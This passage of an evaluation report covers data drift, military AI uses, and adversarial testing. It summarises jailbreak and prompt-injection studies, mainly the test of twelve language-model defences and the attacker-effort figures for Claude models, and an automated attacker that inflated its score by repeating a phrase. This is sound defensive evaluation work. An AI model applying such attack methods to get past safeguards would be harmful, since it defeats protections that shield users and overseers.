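This formula assumes that a detector loses the same number of points in every period. It might instead lose the same proportion of its remaining score, about 5.7 percent per half-year in this example. Both assumptions give a shelf life of about 19 months, but if the company could accept a score of 60 percent, the first would give 43 months and the second 48. The results in the table stop at two years after a detector's training period, so there is no data to test which assumption holds after that.

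A decay rate from one dataset may not apply to another. In *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (2025), Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues tested malware detectors on two Android datasets covering the same time frame and found striking differences in performance. A detector's score therefore depends on more than its age, and a company would get a better estimate of the decay rate from programs on its own computers than from a published figure.

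A shelf life is also accurate only if the data keep changing at the same pace. That pace can change suddenly, as it did with the Kyoto network detectors, and attackers can make a detector obsolete in a week by switching to new malware. It is safer to treat the shelf life as the latest date for retraining and to check the incoming data before then.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples of one measurement, such as how long network connections last. For each sample, let G(x) be the share of cases with a value of x or less. G is the sample's cumulative distribution, and it rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The test finds the largest gap between the two distributions:

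D = the maximum over x of |G_old(x) − G_new(x)|

D is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and 1 if every value in one sample is lower than every value in the other.

Suppose five old connections lasted 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 seconds, and five new ones lasted 7, 8, 10, 11 and 12 seconds. At x = 4, G_old is 0.6 because three of the five old connections lasted 4 seconds or less, while G_new is 0. At x = 6, G_old is 0.8 and G_new is 0. At x = 7, G_new rises to 0.2, so the gap shrinks to 0.6. The gap never exceeds 0.8, so D = 0.8.

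The evaluator then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. Two samples of five from the same distribution give a D of at least 0.8 about 8 percent of the time. That is above the usual 5 percent threshold, so these ten connections are not enough evidence of a shift, even though the new ones look much longer.

For large samples of sizes n and m, the 5 percent threshold is approximately:

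D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

With 1,000 connections in each sample, the threshold is about 0.061. With 100,000 in each, it is about 0.006, so the test detects changes far too small to affect a detector. Evaluators should therefore consider the size of D as well as whether it exceeds the threshold. The threshold also assumes independent cases, but network connections often come in bursts from the same machine, which makes chance differences larger than the formula allows.

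A detector may use hundreds of measurements, but the test applies to only one at a time. An evaluator who tests 100 of them at the 5 percent level should expect about five false alarms even if nothing has changed. A common correction divides 5 percent by the number of tests, so the evaluator would test each of the 100 measurements at the 0.05 percent level.

Testing measurements separately can also miss a change in how they relate to each other. Suppose an office's large file transfers used to happen at night and its small ones during the day, and the two then swap. If there are equally many of each, the distributions of size and time both stay the same. Separate tests of size and time would not detect the change, although a large daytime transfer might once have been a sign of theft.

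Like other comparisons of inputs alone, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no labels but misses concept shift. It can also flag a shift that is harmless because the detector barely uses the measurement that changed. Segmentation needs labelled cases from several periods, but it measures how many attacks the detector misses, which is what the company cares about. Steier and colleagues recommend the test alongside segmentation, as an additional way to detect or confirm a shift.

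### Spare parts for the A-10C

The Air Force deploys flying units with kits of spare parts, called readiness spares packages, that should last 30 days. Packing too many parts is expensive, but a shortage can ground aircraft. In the third volume, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) use past data on the A-10C, a ground-attack aircraft, to test whether several machine-learning models can predict part failures more accurately than the Air Force's current software.

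That software, the aircraft sustainability model, originated in the 1970s. Aerospace & Defense Technology's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance* (2024) describes how it works. The model predicts how many of each part will fail at a base within 30 days, then uses the stock on the shelf to estimate the shortfall. It calculates how many aircraft the shortfall will leave unable to fly, and lists the parts to buy that would most increase the number of working aircraft within the budget.

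The failure predictions use a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of k failures when failures are independent and their average number is μ:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

For example, if a part fails twice in 30 days on average, a unit with four spares has about a 5 percent chance of needing a fifth.

Zhang and colleagues found that the current method predicted failures poorly for many parts. Their AI model predicted them better, which made it much more cost-effective. However, the current method came quite close to the AI model's performance once they updated it with data. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from using the maintenance records, and the Air Force could get most of the benefit by using them without machine learning.

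Staff have to extract the records from Air Force databases through scripts, drop-down lists and nested menus, and then clean them extensively. Zhang and colleagues considered AI practical only as a proof of concept until the Air Force builds a better way to collect the data. They also advised against using AI to decide which depot should send which part to which base, because splitting the failures by location would leave too few examples. A part that fails 60 times a year across the fleet might fail only twice a year at each of 30 bases.

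A more basic problem is that the records come from peacetime. Zhang and colleagues say that AI cannot make up for the scarcity of wartime data, and that it is unclear whether kits based on peacetime data would be adequate in war. If the part in the example averaged four failures in 30 days instead of two, the chance of needing a fifth spare would rise from 5 percent to 37 percent. Planners can adjust for some wartime changes. For example, if a part wears out in proportion to flying hours, they can double the expected failures when they expect twice as much flying. But peacetime records contain little about battle damage or repairs at a base under attack.

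It can be hard to predict even whether a figure will be higher or lower in wartime than in peacetime. An earlier RAND study of Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq, found that the availability of deployed fighters exceeded peacetime rates, though it declined during the campaign. Availability also fell notably in some units that had not deployed. A planner therefore could not simply have assumed that war would leave fewer aircraft ready to fly. These figures do not show that fewer parts failed, because availability also depends on how many spares and mechanics a unit has.

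For parts that rarely fail, Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the model's cost function, the formula that penalises its errors in training, so that it errs towards predicting too many failures. If two failures are expected and the penalties for a missing part and a surplus one are equal, the best number of spares is two. If the penalty for a missing part is ten times larger, the best number is four. They also suggest survival analysis, which predicts how long a part will last. It can make better use of scarce data because it includes parts that have not yet failed, such as one that has flown 2,000 hours.

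Regular retraining would let a model adapt during a war, but it would help less with the first kit, which a unit has to pack before there is any data from the war.

### Wargames

In a military wargame, people play the opposing sides of a hypothetical conflict while referees decide the results of their moves. AI had beaten the best human players at games such as Go, and advocates suggested that it could make wargames more effective or extend them to new problems. Geist, Frank and Menthe (2024) assess the limits of this idea and the investments that could make AI useful in wargames in the fourth volume.

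AI's success at Go does not transfer easily to wargames. A Go program can learn by playing itself millions of times because a computer can apply the rules instantly and always determine who won. In many wargames, human referees judge the results of moves, and one game can take days. Designers could write simpler rules that a computer can run quickly, but a program trained to win might then exploit mistakes in those rules. For instance, if the rules let fuel reach a remote island too quickly, the program could learn a strategy that depends on impossible deliveries. Officers may also run a game to find out why a plan fails, rather than to win.

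Another difficulty is representing the enemy. *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* (Davis and Bracken, 2022) discusses wargames about conflicts with countries that have weapons of mass destruction. It argues that AI should help players understand how uncertain or mistaken adversaries might see the situation. But a model has few past crises to learn this from, and those may be a poor guide to what different leaders would do with different weapons. A model of the enemy therefore depends heavily on its designers' assumptions, and playing more games against it does not test those assumptions.

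The Air Force has continued to pursue the use of AI in wargames. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI*, the service's futures directorate asked companies to help it move from "traditional, analog methods" to a fully digital approach. In January 2026, NTSA, a trade association for military training and simulation, reported that the Air Force was working on WarMatrix, a concept for using a cloud-based AI system in its wargames. Thomas Lawhead, an Air Force strategy official, said that preparing the two sides of a game had generally taken six months to a year. Even if AI greatly shortened this preparation, it could still represent the enemy badly.

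### Mission planning

Mission planning includes assigning aircraft to targets and finding routes to them. In the fifth volume, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) studied a common planning problem, getting a group of aircraft through enemy airspace. They used RAND's simulation software to compare reinforcement learning with an optimisation method from operations research, the mathematical study of how to allocate resources.

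An optimiser starts from a fixed description of the problem, such as a map m of the enemy's missile batteries, and searches for the route q with the lowest cost:

best route = the q that minimises C(q, m)

The cost C might combine fuel with the risk of being shot down. If another battery appears, m changes and the old route may no longer be good.

Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy, a rule for choosing the next move based on the current situation. The policy controls many simulated flights. The training program assigns numerical rewards for good results, such as reaching the target, and penalties for bad ones, such as flying within range of a missile battery. It then adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Training takes a long time, but the finished policy can respond quickly when a new battery appears.

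Scholl and colleagues found that AI typically performed worse than operations research. They did not find this surprising, since operations research is designed for well-defined optimisation problems. But they concluded that AI can be more robust and responsive when the environment changes, because an operations research solution is only meant for a static problem.

An invented example shows how the better method can depend on the test. Suppose an optimised route has a 4 percent risk of losing an aircraft if the map is right, but a 30 percent risk if a new battery appears during the flight. A learned policy has risks of 7 percent and 12 percent in the same two cases. If p is the probability of a new battery, the policy is safer when:

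7(1 − p) + 12p < 4(1 − p) + 30p

The policy has the lower average risk when p, the share of missions on which a new battery appears, is above 1/7, or about 14 percent. An evaluator who tests both methods only on fixed maps would choose the optimiser, but if a new battery appeared on one mission in five, the optimised route would have an average risk of 9.2 percent and the policy 8 percent.

The learned policy copes better with change than the conventional method does, but it performs worse in steady conditions. This is an exception to the usual pattern, in which AI does well until conditions change. The policy's advantage depends partly on how long the optimiser takes to find a new route. An optimiser that could do so within seconds would be much less vulnerable to a new battery.

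Scholl and colleagues recommend using reinforcement learning to plan routes for uncrewed aircraft, with operators reviewing the results. This method could update a flight plan in seconds rather than minutes. Even if the new plan is not the best one, the aircraft can follow it immediately while the operators work out a better one by their usual methods.

The policy learned to respond to threats in a simulator, but a real enemy might move its batteries in ways the simulator does not include. The result also depends on the reward function. *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier RAND study of AI-assisted mission planning, warned that reward functions can drastically change an AI's behaviour, often in unexpected ways. Scholl and colleagues therefore want the Air Force to train AI specialists who understand mission planning, because specialists without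 that knowledge might not recognise bad behaviour and so could not design a suitable reward function.

### Attackers, missing data and newer models

RAND tested particular methods on narrow problems. For example, its finding that AI typically planned worse comes from using reinforcement learning on a routing problem that suits an optimiser. This is weak evidence about what a current language model could do, especially one that can run an optimiser itself.

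The study also contains little evidence about live opponents. The attackers recorded in security datasets were not trying to evade the detector that researchers later trained on that data. The simulated air defences could surprise the planner, but no human enemy was studying its routes to find a weakness. RAND's evidence is stronger on old and missing data. An evaluator could use its segmentation test to decide how often to retrain a detector, but would need a different test to measure how the detector performs against someone who can probe it.

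Newer models have eased two major practical obstacles in the RAND study. AI agents can now write much of the software for extracting and cleaning maintenance records, and for connecting a simulator to a training program in another programming language. The agents still need access to the databases, and someone has to check that a field means the same thing at every base. There is still demand for such tools. *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has turned to AI while it faces parts shortages and significant maintenance delays.

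Planning tools also now produce more results, and produce them faster, according to a general quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. But the general expects that "for the foreseeable future" a person will have to check whether each plan is viable.

Better models may also help malware detectors stay accurate for longer. A language model that can read a program's code might recognise that the program steals passwords even if it belongs to an unfamiliar malware family. But attackers can use language models to write new malware faster, so the net effect is uncertain.

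A better model cannot predict wartime failure rates from peacetime records that lack the relevant information. The Air Force could collect some of that information by flying A-10Cs at wartime rates in an exercise and recording which parts fail. This would show the effect of heavier flying, but planners would still have to estimate battle damage from past wars or from tests on individual parts.

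## Opponents who choose the inputs

A model's average error poorly predicts its performance against an opponent who can find the inputs the model gets wrong and supply only those.

### From average error to worst error

The field error R(F) is an average over the cases that a model meets in use. Now suppose an opponent can alter each input x before it reaches the model. Let A(x) be the set of versions the opponent is able to produce, including x itself. The worst-case error is:

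R_worst(F) = the average, over (x, y) from F, of the maximum of ℓ(f(x′), y) for x′ in A(x)

As before, ℓ is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, so a case counts as an error if any version the opponent can produce leads to a wrong output. The right answer y is the same for every version. For example, it is still "tank" when a net covers the tank. Since A(x) includes x, the worst-case error is never lower than the average error.

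Suppose a recogniser misses 5 percent of an army's trucks in each of four paint patterns, and each pattern hides different trucks because of where they are parked. If the army picks patterns at random, it hides 5 percent of its trucks on average, but if it knows which pattern works where, it can hide 20 percent.

A worst-case error is meaningless unless the evaluator specifies A(x), the set of versions of an input x that the opponent can choose from. An army that adds a fifth camouflage pattern can hide at least as many trucks as before, and possibly more. Evaluators can rarely calculate the maximum error, because A(x) usually contains too many versions to check. They search it for failures instead, which gives a lower limit on the worst-case error, since a better search might find more.

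### Repeated attempts

Some attackers need to succeed only once. Someone who wants dangerous instructions from a chatbot loses little from 99 refusals if the next attempt works. If a fraction p of inputs cause a failure and the attacker's tries are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a system fails on 1 percent of inputs, an opponent who tries 100 inputs at random will find a failure with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. With 300 tries, the probability is about 95 percent.

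An attacker who learns from each try needs fewer tries than one who guesses at random. Suppose the inputs fall into 100 equal groups, and the model fails on every input in one group and on no others. Random guessing takes 100 tries on average to find a failure. But if each response showed the attacker which half of the remaining groups contained the failures, seven responses would be enough to identify the group, because 2^7 is more than 100. Real feedback is seldom that clear, but an attacker can use even a slight drop in a confidence score to tell which changes are worth pursuing.

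### The parts of an adversarial evaluation

An evaluator begins with a threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and of what the attacker can change. It should cover the whole system, because an attacker who can jam a drone's radio link may not need to fool its recognition software.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access an attacker may have to a model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output. With black-box access to scores, the attacker can send inputs and see the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. With the most limited access, the attacker sees only the final answer, as most users of a commercial chatbot do. Even then, the attacker can develop an attack on a different model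 and try it on the target, which researchers call a transfer attack.

The opponent's budget may be set in attempts, computing, money or hours of expert work. The alterations are usually limited too. For example, a patch meant to hide a pedestrian has to fit on a shirt.

The success criterion needs as much care as the budget, because an automated attacker will exploit a bad one. Nasr and colleagues scored one of their attacking programs partly by how likely the target was to produce a certain phrase. The program learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score without showing whether the defence worked. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

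An evaluator chooses between static and adaptive attacks. A static attack, such as an entry in a published list of jailbreaks, is fixed before anyone knows which system it will be used on. An adaptive attacker tries something, observes the result, keeps what worked best and revises it for the defence being tested. Static attacks are easy to run and make systems easy to compare, but a developer can block every entry on a list without making the system much harder to attack in other ways.

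### A superhuman program that lost at Go

The best Go programs seemed like good candidates for models without serious weaknesses. They were far stronger than any human, they had learned by playing against themselves, and their opponents could only place stones or pass.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, so that it learned to beat KataGo in particular. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not read its parameters.

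The researchers' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another attacker, which won by getting KataGo to let a large ring of its own stones be captured. This attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

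A program trained to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, lost to human amateurs, which shows that it was not better at Go in general. It beat KataGo by steering games into positions that KataGo misjudged. Human experts learned the same strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to the training data. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own by training new attackers against each defended program.

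The added positions defended KataGo well against the original attacker. But a new attacker won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version with a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. A new ring attack won 56 percent of games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which they trained an attacker and taught KataGo to beat it. The final version of KataGo usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing used to train that version, won 81 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move and 4 percent when it examined 4,096. The last attacker from the nine rounds did better against deeper search, winning 42 percent of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

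The third defence was a Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the old design had caused the problem. An attacker adapted to the new program beat it in 78 percent of games.

These results show that a program can be superhuman on average and still play poorly in its worst case. They are now two to four years old and do not show how well current Go programs would resist a new attack. The defender had some advantages, since learning to resist a known attack took little computing, and finding the attacks in the nine rounds took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. But a test against only the old attackers would have made the defences look more successful than they were.

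### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did something similar with 12 published defences for language models. The defences were meant to stop either jailbreaks or prompt injection, and most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The defences took four approaches. Some added instructions to the prompt, such as a reminder of the user's request. Some trained the model on examples of attacks. Others used a separate filter to flag suspicious text, or relied on a hidden check that the attacker was not supposed to know about.

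For each defence, the researchers chose from four types of attack: input changes calculated from the model's parameters, attacks written by a language model trained to produce them, attacks found by an automated search that repeatedly revised its best attempts, and attacks devised by people in a competition. They allowed a lot of computing power and often let the attacker know how the defence worked. They wanted to learn whether a defence could be broken at all, and did not measure how hard this would be for an ordinary attacker.

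Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defences tested. Against one model trained to resist prompt injection, a standard set of attacks had a reported success rate of 2 percent, while an adaptive search reached 96 percent. Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different request to see whether it takes the same actions. The search succeeded against MELON 76 percent of the time without knowing about the defence and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of it.

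The table gives results for two models acting as agents that use software tools. The static attack is a single fixed template, and the adaptive attack is the automated search with up to 800 attempts per case.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
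| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who tested only with that attack could have added any of the seven defences and reported an attack success rate of zero, although the defence had contributed nothing to the result.

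PIGuard reduced the success of adaptive attacks on Gemini the most, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74 percent to 39 percent. An evaluator should report task completion alongside attack success, since a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack but leave the agent unable to do any tasks.

More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them might try a scenario that the search attempted once. Three people tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

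The competition also shows how much an attack success rate depends on what the evaluator counts. In one challenge, only 0.2 percent of submissions against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching succeeded, but that was enough to break the defence.

The study does not show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all of an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems suit only some jobs, since an agent can plan in advance to summarise an email, for example, but not to follow whatever instructions the email contains. GPT-5 Mini was also harder to break than the other models. The researchers expect that a larger budget would break it too, but they did not test this.

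### Patches on pedestrians

Attackers can also alter physical objects. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested patches designed to hide the person wearing them. They tried the patches on eleven models that draw a box around a person in an image: six object detectors and five small vision-language models, which take a written request such as "locate the person".

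The researchers had white-box access and designed a separate patch for each model. A patch can hide someone by covering part of the body, so they first put a plain grey patch on each person. They counted an attack as successful only if the model found the person with the grey patch and missed the same person with the designed one. Success rates ranged from 9 to 78 percent on photographs similar to those used to design the patches.

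They then tried the same patches on 999 images of pedestrians taken from moving cars. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others, but several models began to fail in a different way, drawing a box in the wrong place instead of drawing none. The table shows each kind of failure as a percentage of the images on which the model had passed the grey-patch test.

| Model | Similar photos: no box | Similar photos: wrong box | Driving images: no box | Driving images: wrong box |
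|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language) | 56.7 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 30.8 |
| GDINO-Tiny (detector with text labels) | 49.4 | 14.2 | 8.8 | 53.3 |
| GDINO-Base (detector with text labels) | 29.9 | 25.0 | 1.4 | 38.9 |
| YOLO11s (conventional detector) | 72.8 | 5.5 | 81.5 | 4.6 |

For InternVL3-2B, the total fell from 57.7 to 35.4 percent, but Liang and colleagues argue that the remaining failures are more dangerous, because the rest of the system can detect a missing box but cannot easily tell a wrong box from a right one. Their argument holds only if the system has other evidence that someone is there, perhaps from radar or an earlier video frame. Otherwise, a missing box looks the same as an empty road.

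The researchers only added the patches digitally, so the results do not show how well they would work printed on cloth in the rain. Even without a patch, InternVL3-2B found only 27.6 percent of the pedestrians in the driving images, which makes its results there less reliable. The same patch's success rate against MiniCPM-V 4.6, another vision-language model, ranged from 9.2 to 42.7 percent depending on which of four wordings was used to ask the model to find the person.

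### Fake images after platform processing

Images also change before they reach a detector, because social media platforms resize and compress them and users share screenshots. These changes could erase an attacker's small alterations, so an attack that works on the original file may fail online. An attacker can prepare by simulating the changes and keeping only alterations that survive them.

In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) altered AI-generated images to fool detectors. They altered only a strip along the top or bottom of the image, where people often add captions, and changed each pixel by at most about 6 percent of its range. When they made a separate alteration to the bottom strip of each fake image, one detector's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.705, and the share of fakes that passed as real rose from 5.5 to 78 percent. When they applied a single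 pattern to many images, 34.5 percent of the fakes passed.

The 78 percent figure may be too high. Budhkar and colleagues also report 88.5 percent accuracy under the same attack, and the two figures can't both be right if half the images were fakes. In a second analysis of the same detector and strip, the AUC was 0.938 and 35.6 percent of fakes passed as real, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 29 to 42 percent. That is still far more than the 1 percent that passed without the attack. The fakes all came from one image generator and ten prompts, so the size of the effect could be quite different for a commercial detector trained on many sources.

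### Attacks on ageing malware detectors

Drift and attack can also occur together. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) trained seven kinds of Android malware detector on apps from 2008 to 2020 and attacked them with data from the same year and from later years. It developed the attacks on a simple stand-in model and transferred them to the detectors.

The detectors' accuracy under attack fell as the gap between training and test years grew. Some of this decline was due to ordinary drift, which would have lowered accuracy even without an attacker. But in several cases, accuracy fell more steeply under attack than on unaltered apps, especially for detectors trained on the earliest years. An evaluator who measured drift and attacks separately could therefore underestimate their combined effect. Retraining on all the earlier data helped, but accuracy under attack remained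 lower than it had been on apps from the detectors' own training year.

The results depended heavily on what the attacker could change. The main attack reversed an average of 18 to 22 percent of correct answers when the detectors used the permissions and other features that an app declares, but less than 1 percent when they used counts of what the app did while running. The researchers altered lists of features rather than working apps, so some of the successful changes might be impossible to make without breaking the malware.

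Another attack method had a success rate of zero because of a rule the researchers used to keep altered features valid (a permission, for example, is either present or absent). For declared features, this rule undid all of the method's changes, so the detectors were not what stopped the attack. Before crediting a defence with stopping an attack, an evaluator should check that the attack changed the input.

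### Success at each level of effort

Tests that give attackers very large resources can overstate the risk in the field. Few people who attack a chatbot have its parameters, a description of its defences and a cluster of computers. A company may ban an account after a few suspicious requests, and many attackers will give up or look for an easier target. A defence that a laboratory can break in a day might still stop most real attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they describe filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers.

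Evaluators assume a powerful attacker because security researchers traditionally do. Designs leak, and a defence that depends on secrecy may then fail suddenly. A good cipher remains secure even against someone who knows exactly how it works, because breaking it would take more computing than anyone has. A defence is not secure in this way if someone who knows its design can break it with a day of rented computing.

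Instead of testing a single attacker budget, evaluators can report an attacker-effort curve, S(b), which is the share of attacked tasks in which an attacker with budget b succeeds. Static tests often cover only the low-budget end of the curve, and tests with very large budgets estimate the success rate at the high-budget end.

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the rate would be 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after a hundred. The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. For example, if each attempt succeeded 9.4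 percent of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest, the single-attempt rate would still be 4.7 percent, but the rate after repeated attempts would never pass 50 percent. Evaluators should therefore measure success over many attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

The success rate of repeated attacks on the same model can vary by product. According to February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 percent without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

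Later models have done better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, compared with 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios, although a sample of that size does not prove that the true success rate is zero.

Evaluators can also measure effort in working time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks its experts to find universal jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise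 from minutes to several hours. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so a test that recorded only success or failure would not have shown the improvement.

To estimate field risk from a curve, an evaluator also needs to know how much effort real attackers make:

expected success rate = the sum over b of (share of attackers with budget b) × S(b)

Suppose 90 percent of attackers try once, 9 percent try ten times and 1 percent try a hundred times. Based on the Opus 4.5 curve, about 7.9 percent of them would succeed. That is well above the single-attempt rate of 4.7 percent, but far below the 63 percent that evaluators would measure if they allowed every attacker a hundred attempts.

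This calculation assumes attackers work separately, but they can share what they find. If one person spends several hours finding a universal jailbreak and posts it online, thousands of others can use it with a few minutes' effort until the developer blocks it. The most persistent attackers may also intend the most harm, so an evaluator may want to give their successes more weight.

Not every attack that succeeds in a test would cause harm in use. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher shared apparent jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general, already public information. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got around its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Such a review is useful evidence about actual use, but it can miss attacks that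 the company's monitoring does not recognise.

Attacker-effort curves also go out of date as attackers get better tools. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks in their automated search, and a stronger model might break the same defences in fewer attempts.

The attack budget a test should assume depends on the likely opponents. An army can spend months on a single attack, and it may capture a drone and study the model inside. Evaluators therefore have more reason to assume white-box access and a large budget when they test a military recogniser than when they test a shopping assistant.

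## Simulators, flight tests and planning exercises

Armed forces can't test a system against a real enemy before a war, and even practice fights between real jets are dangerous and expensive. Developers therefore do most of the training, and much of the testing, in simulators. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) explains that air-combat programs need large amounts of data, but data from real aircraft are scarce, costly to gather and often classified. A program's skill carries over better to real flight if the simulator accurately reproduces how jets, sensors and weapons behave.

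### What the designers of a simulator decide

A simulator calculates what would happen if a system took a certain action. Designers of an aircraft simulator have to decide how the aircraft responds to its controls, what its sensors detect, which moves are possible and how the opponent behaves. They simplify all four, partly because nobody knows every detail and partly because more detail slows the simulator, which leaves the system less practice.

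A program can learn to exploit these simplifications. Suppose a simulator overstates how tightly a jet can turn at low speed. Pilots who try the simulator may never notice, because they seldom fly that slowly in a fight. But a program that practises millions of fights will probably discover that slow turns win, and then use them constantly. The problem comes from the way training selects programs:

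simulated success rate = real success rate + the simulator's error for that program

Training favours programs with a high simulated success rate, which can come from skill or from the simulator overstating how well a program would do in real fights. Suppose a skilful program would win 70 percent of real fights and 72 percent of simulated ones, while a program that relies on slow turns would win 55 percent of real fights and 85 percent of simulated ones. Training would favour the second program, even though it would win fewer real fights.

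A program can also overfit its opponents, learning their habits instead of how to fight well. Suppose a simulated opponent breaks right in 80 percent of fights, and a program trained against it wins 90 percent of those fights but only 30 percent of the rest. The program wins 78 percent overall. A real pilot who noticed the weakness would always break left, and the program would then win only 30 percent, even if the simulator's physics were perfect. Developers can reduce the problem by using varied opponents or by having the program play against copies of itself. Self-play doesn't always prevent it, though, since KataGo trained that way and still lost to unfamiliar strategies.

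### Measuring the sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's performance in a simulator and in the physical world. To measure it, evaluators run the same scenarios in both, matching the starting positions, speeds, weather and opponent's manoeuvres as closely as they can. Let s_i be 1 if the system succeeds in scenario i in the simulator and 0 if it fails, and let r_i be the same for the physical test. Then:

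gap = (1/n) × the sum of (s_i − r_i) over the n matched scenarios

The simulated and real scenarios have to match because other differences can hide the simulator's errors. If the simulated opponents were experts and the real ones were students, a program might do equally well against both even though the simulator was badly wrong.

Suppose a program wins 18 of 20 simulated fights and 13 of the matching real ones, a gap of 25 points. It wins six scenarios only in the simulator and one only in the air. If simulated and real fights were equally hard, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as six to one, in either direction, about one time in eight. Twenty flights are therefore too few to establish even a gap of this size with much confidence.

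Evaluators can learn more from each flight by comparing the real and simulated flight paths as well as the results. They can feed the control commands recorded in flight into the simulator and see where the simulated jet goes. If it turns more tightly than the real jet did, the flight model is wrong. If the paths agree but the program gave different commands in flight than in the simulated fight, the likely cause is the information it received, which may have been late or noisy.

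Even a carefully measured gap covers only part of the drop from simulator to war:

simulated success − field success = (simulated success − flight-test success) + (flight-test success − field success)

Matched flights measure the first bracket. The second includes jamming, deception and enemy tactics that the test range also lacked.

### Varying and correcting the simulator

Developers can make a program less dependent on one simulator's errors by varying the simulator's settings during training, a technique called domain randomisation. If they are unsure how much drag an aircraft has, they can use a different value in each simulated flight. Training then maximises the program's average success rate over a range of settings, instead of its success rate at a single best guess. The resulting program usually does a little worse when the best guess is right and better when it is wrong. The technique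 helps much less with effects that the designers left out of the simulator, such as cloud that blocks an infrared sensor.

Developers can use field data to narrow the range, by searching for the settings that minimise the total squared difference between simulated and recorded flight paths. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a model of the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force uses to test autonomous flight. The model's builders had fitted simple equations to flight-test data from various flight conditions, then combined them. The researchers designed their collision-avoidance software with a simpler model and checked it with this more detailed one.

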